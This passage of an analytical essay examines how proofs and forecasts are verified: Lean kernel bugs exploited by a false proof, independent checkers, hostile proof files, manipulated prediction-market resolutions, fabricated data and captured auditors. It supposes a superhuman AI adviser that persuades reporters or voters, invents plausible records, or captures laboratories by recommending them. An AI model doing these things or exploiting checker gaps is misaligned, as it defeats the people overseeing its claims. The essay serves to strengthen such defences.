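Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had missed but missed a different one, and the false proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that other proofs could combine the kernel's bug with unrelated bugs in an external checker, and urges users to update both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

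In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of second checkers. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Such checkers need the complete proof, which takes up a great deal of memory. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare won't start either. He preferred an older design that protects the kernel from the rest of the program and doesn't store complete proofs.

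Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further bugs OpenAI's system had found in the kernel. That is good evidence that a second checker helps. But friendly researchers found those bugs by looking for them, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has yet caught a false proof published as real.

The 0.01% figure also understates the risk from a deliberate attacker. Accidental errors in two unrelated programs rarely coincide because their probabilities multiply. But an attacker can search each program for a bug and combine the bugs, so the search costs only add. If finding a bug costs $1 million in computing per checker, beating five checkers might cost little more than $5 million. However, the bugs must work in the same proof and be unfixed at the same time. If the attacker has a working bug in each checker 10% of the time, independently, all five are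 vulnerable together only one hour in 100,000. Fixing bugs quickly may therefore matter as much as adding checkers.

Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command can run a proof through all of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes where they came from, which determines what faults they are likely to share:

- Nanoda is the checker that Bailey wrote.
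- Lean4lean copied its handling of the relevant definitions from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too.
- Con-leche comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy human supervision.
- Con-ron is an AI translation of con-leche into the language Rust. It should catch errors that come from Lean's compiler, but it would probably repeat any mistake in con-leche's method.

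In their 2023 plan for provably safe AI, Tegmark and Omohundro said that AI systems would never write the proof-checker. Claude has now written a proof-checker, con-leche, and a proof of Fermat's theorem. Someone who checked that proof with con-leche alone would be relying on the same company's model for both the proof and the check. The proof about con-leche makes this much less worrying, but the shared origin is still a good reason to run nanoda as well.

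Checking a proof with more kernels can't help if the theorem is misstated. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by replacing an exact equation with a subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version is true.

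Very long proofs are another problem. De Moura says the current way of using external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects. One project has over 50 million lines, about four times as many as Anthropic's Fermat proof, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. A claimant could therefore write a proof so long that only one checker can handle it and no human can read it.

A proof file can also attack the computer that checks it, since opening a Lean file can run any program its author put there. Buzzard ran Anthropic's Fermat proof in an isolated environment because, as Xena points out, AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. In the discussion Rute started, a participant noted that a hostile file could even change the installed copy of Lean so that it always accepted certain proofs. An audience that distrusts the claimant should do the final check on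 a separate machine.

### Who decides how a forecast turned out

A forecaster's score depends on someone's decision about how each question turned out. In prediction markets, that decision also determines who gets paid. On Polymarket, one of the largest, anyone can propose an answer. If others keep disputing the proposal, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. People with more tokens have more votes, and they may also have bet on the question.

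In March 2025 bettors on Polymarket had staked about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Token holders voted to settle the bet as "yes", although Ukraine didn't sign a deal until 30 April. According to news reports, one large holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds.

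In a much larger dispute that summer, people had traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit in June, and several news organisations called the outfit a suit, but the token holders decided that it wasn't one. This may have been an honest disagreement, but a vote like this is a weak safeguard when so much money depends on it. Suppose all the tokens together are worth $100 million, and holders of a fifth of them usually vote. An attacker could buy slightly more than another fifth for about $20 million, outvote everyone else, and sell the tokens afterwards. If the scandal halves their price, the attack costs about $10 million, which could be less than the attacker wins.

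Someone can also tamper with the source a question relies on. In November 2025 a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Just before the market resolved, the map showed a Russian advance at an important crossroads in the town. The advance then disappeared. The institute said somebody had made an unauthorised edit, but did not say who or why.

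In March 2026 Polymarket bettors pressed Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, to change a report. He had written that an Iranian missile struck open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. They urged him to write that only fragments from an interception had landed, because an intercepted missile didn't count as a strike under the rules of the question they had bet on. He refused, and some of them threatened to kill him. He went to the police.

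Fabian was an ordinary witness until a bet depended on his report, and the same could happen to anyone whose word settles a forecast. A superhuman persuader might not need threats, since it could convince the reporter or the voters that the wrong answer was right. A scoring body that relies on human judgement is therefore exposed to the persuasion that the politician adopted the rule to avoid.

Altering a single resolution does little for a long track record. Suppose a forecaster with 300 scored questions wants to improve an average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15, which means removing 15 points of total penalty. Reversing the resolution of a failed 90% forecast removes only 0.8, so the forecaster would need to reverse 19 of them, and somebody would probably notice. A bettor with money on one question needs to reverse only that resolution, and someone who controls the scoring body can change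 as many as they like.

The politician can make tampering harder by choosing questions that several unconnected sources will answer, such as who wins an election. The scoring body should name those sources in advance, save copies of what they publish, and cancel a question if the sources disagree. Nobody who helps decide the answer should have a bet on it.

### Fabricated data and captured institutions

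Laboratories and data companies can invent their results. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. The study supposedly covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, and it reported more deaths among those who took the drug. Within days the World Health Organization paused part of a trial. Outside researchers noticed implausible numbers in the study. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, refused to give independent reviewers all of it, and three of the four authors retracted the study 13 days after it appeared.

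Surgisphere's data could be recognized as suspect because some of its numbers were implausible, but a capable AI system could probably invent patient records with plausible numbers. Repeating the work elsewhere would still be a good test. But about half of published findings fail when others repeat them, so one failure wouldn't show whether the cause was fraud or bad luck.

A checker may also report falsely on the people who pay it, even if it is otherwise honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid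 them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants began to pollute less.

The adviser could capture a checker without bribing anyone. If it recommends which laboratory the politician should hire, laboratories that want more work have a reason to please it. Choosing the laboratory at random from a list that somebody else drew up would remove much of that incentive.

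### One shared checker or many minds

Despite these failures, a proof checker is much easier to defend than a human mind. Its code can be public, so many people and AI systems can search it for flaws, and a fix benefits everyone who installs it. Developers can also recheck old proofs after a repair. By de Moura's figures, con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. People have no comparable way to fix a weakness for flattery, or to recheck a lifetime of conversations for the ones that gave them a false belief.

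The disadvantage of a shared checker is that a successful attack on it misleads everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 officials each judge a false claim for themselves, and each has a 30% chance of believing it. About 300 will believe it, but the other 700 can object. If they all rely on one checker that the claimant has a 1% chance of beating, the average number who believe the claim falls to 10. But there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 believe it and none can object.

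The shared checker is clearly better for most decisions, but when a decision needs wide agreement and is irreversible, a 1% chance of fooling everyone may be worse than a near-certainty of fooling a minority. The comparison also overstates the reliability of human judgement, because it assumes that the officials make mistakes independently. If a superhuman persuader finds an argument that works on one official, it can use the same argument on the other 999.

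Using several checkers reduces the danger, but the audience has to decide what to do when the checkers disagree. Suppose there are three scoring bodies, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. If a claim needs approval from all three, a false claim gets through only if all three are corrupt, a one-in-a-million chance. But a single corrupt body can then block a true claim, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 3%. If two approvals are enough, it takes at least two corrupt bodies to pass a false claim or block a true one, and the chance of that many being corrupt is about 0.03%. Unanimity makes more sense for proofs, where developers can learn from a disagreement between kernels that at least one has a bug. For forecasts, a majority is probably better, because so many people have a reason to block an unwelcome result.

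### Who checks the checker

Any assurance that a verifier is sound comes from another verifier, which might be unsound too. Con-leche has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, but the official Lean kernel checked that proof, and the kernel had several bugs that summer. Rechecking the proof with con-leche would add little, because a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own soundness. Nanoda would be a better choice, since an accidental error in the proof would then have to get past two unrelated programs.

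Even someone who has read every line of a kernel still has to trust the compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into instructions for a machine. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could rig a compiler to add a back door to other programs and to rig every new version of itself, without leaving any trace in the code that people read. A partial defence is to build the checker with two unrelated compilers and compare the results. Running con-leche and con-ron together does something similar.

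In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, which applies to any formal system whose rules a computer could follow and which includes a modest amount of arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody can therefore prove that Lean's full logic is consistent using only that logic, unless it is inconsistent. Any useful proof has to assume something more, and con-leche's proof assumes that a version of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

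Logicians know quite precisely how strong that kind of assumption has to be. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent with the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) strengthened this result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showing that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so a mathematician who already accepts that version of set theory takes no further risk by relying on Lean's logic to prove it, though the kernel could still have bugs.

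Gödel's theorem is no reason to think that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. It wouldn't be reassuring if a system could prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a program follows a given set of rules. De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic, so a proof of this kind could have ruled it out. The theorem has no bearing on whether a token vote was honest or a laboratory invented its data.

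In practice, people stop checking when the remaining doubt is too small to justify the effort of another check. Until then, it is best to check wherever an error is most likely. A politician with one afternoon to examine the adviser's proof about the confidential file should look at the office's access log before considering any assumptions about inaccessible cardinals.
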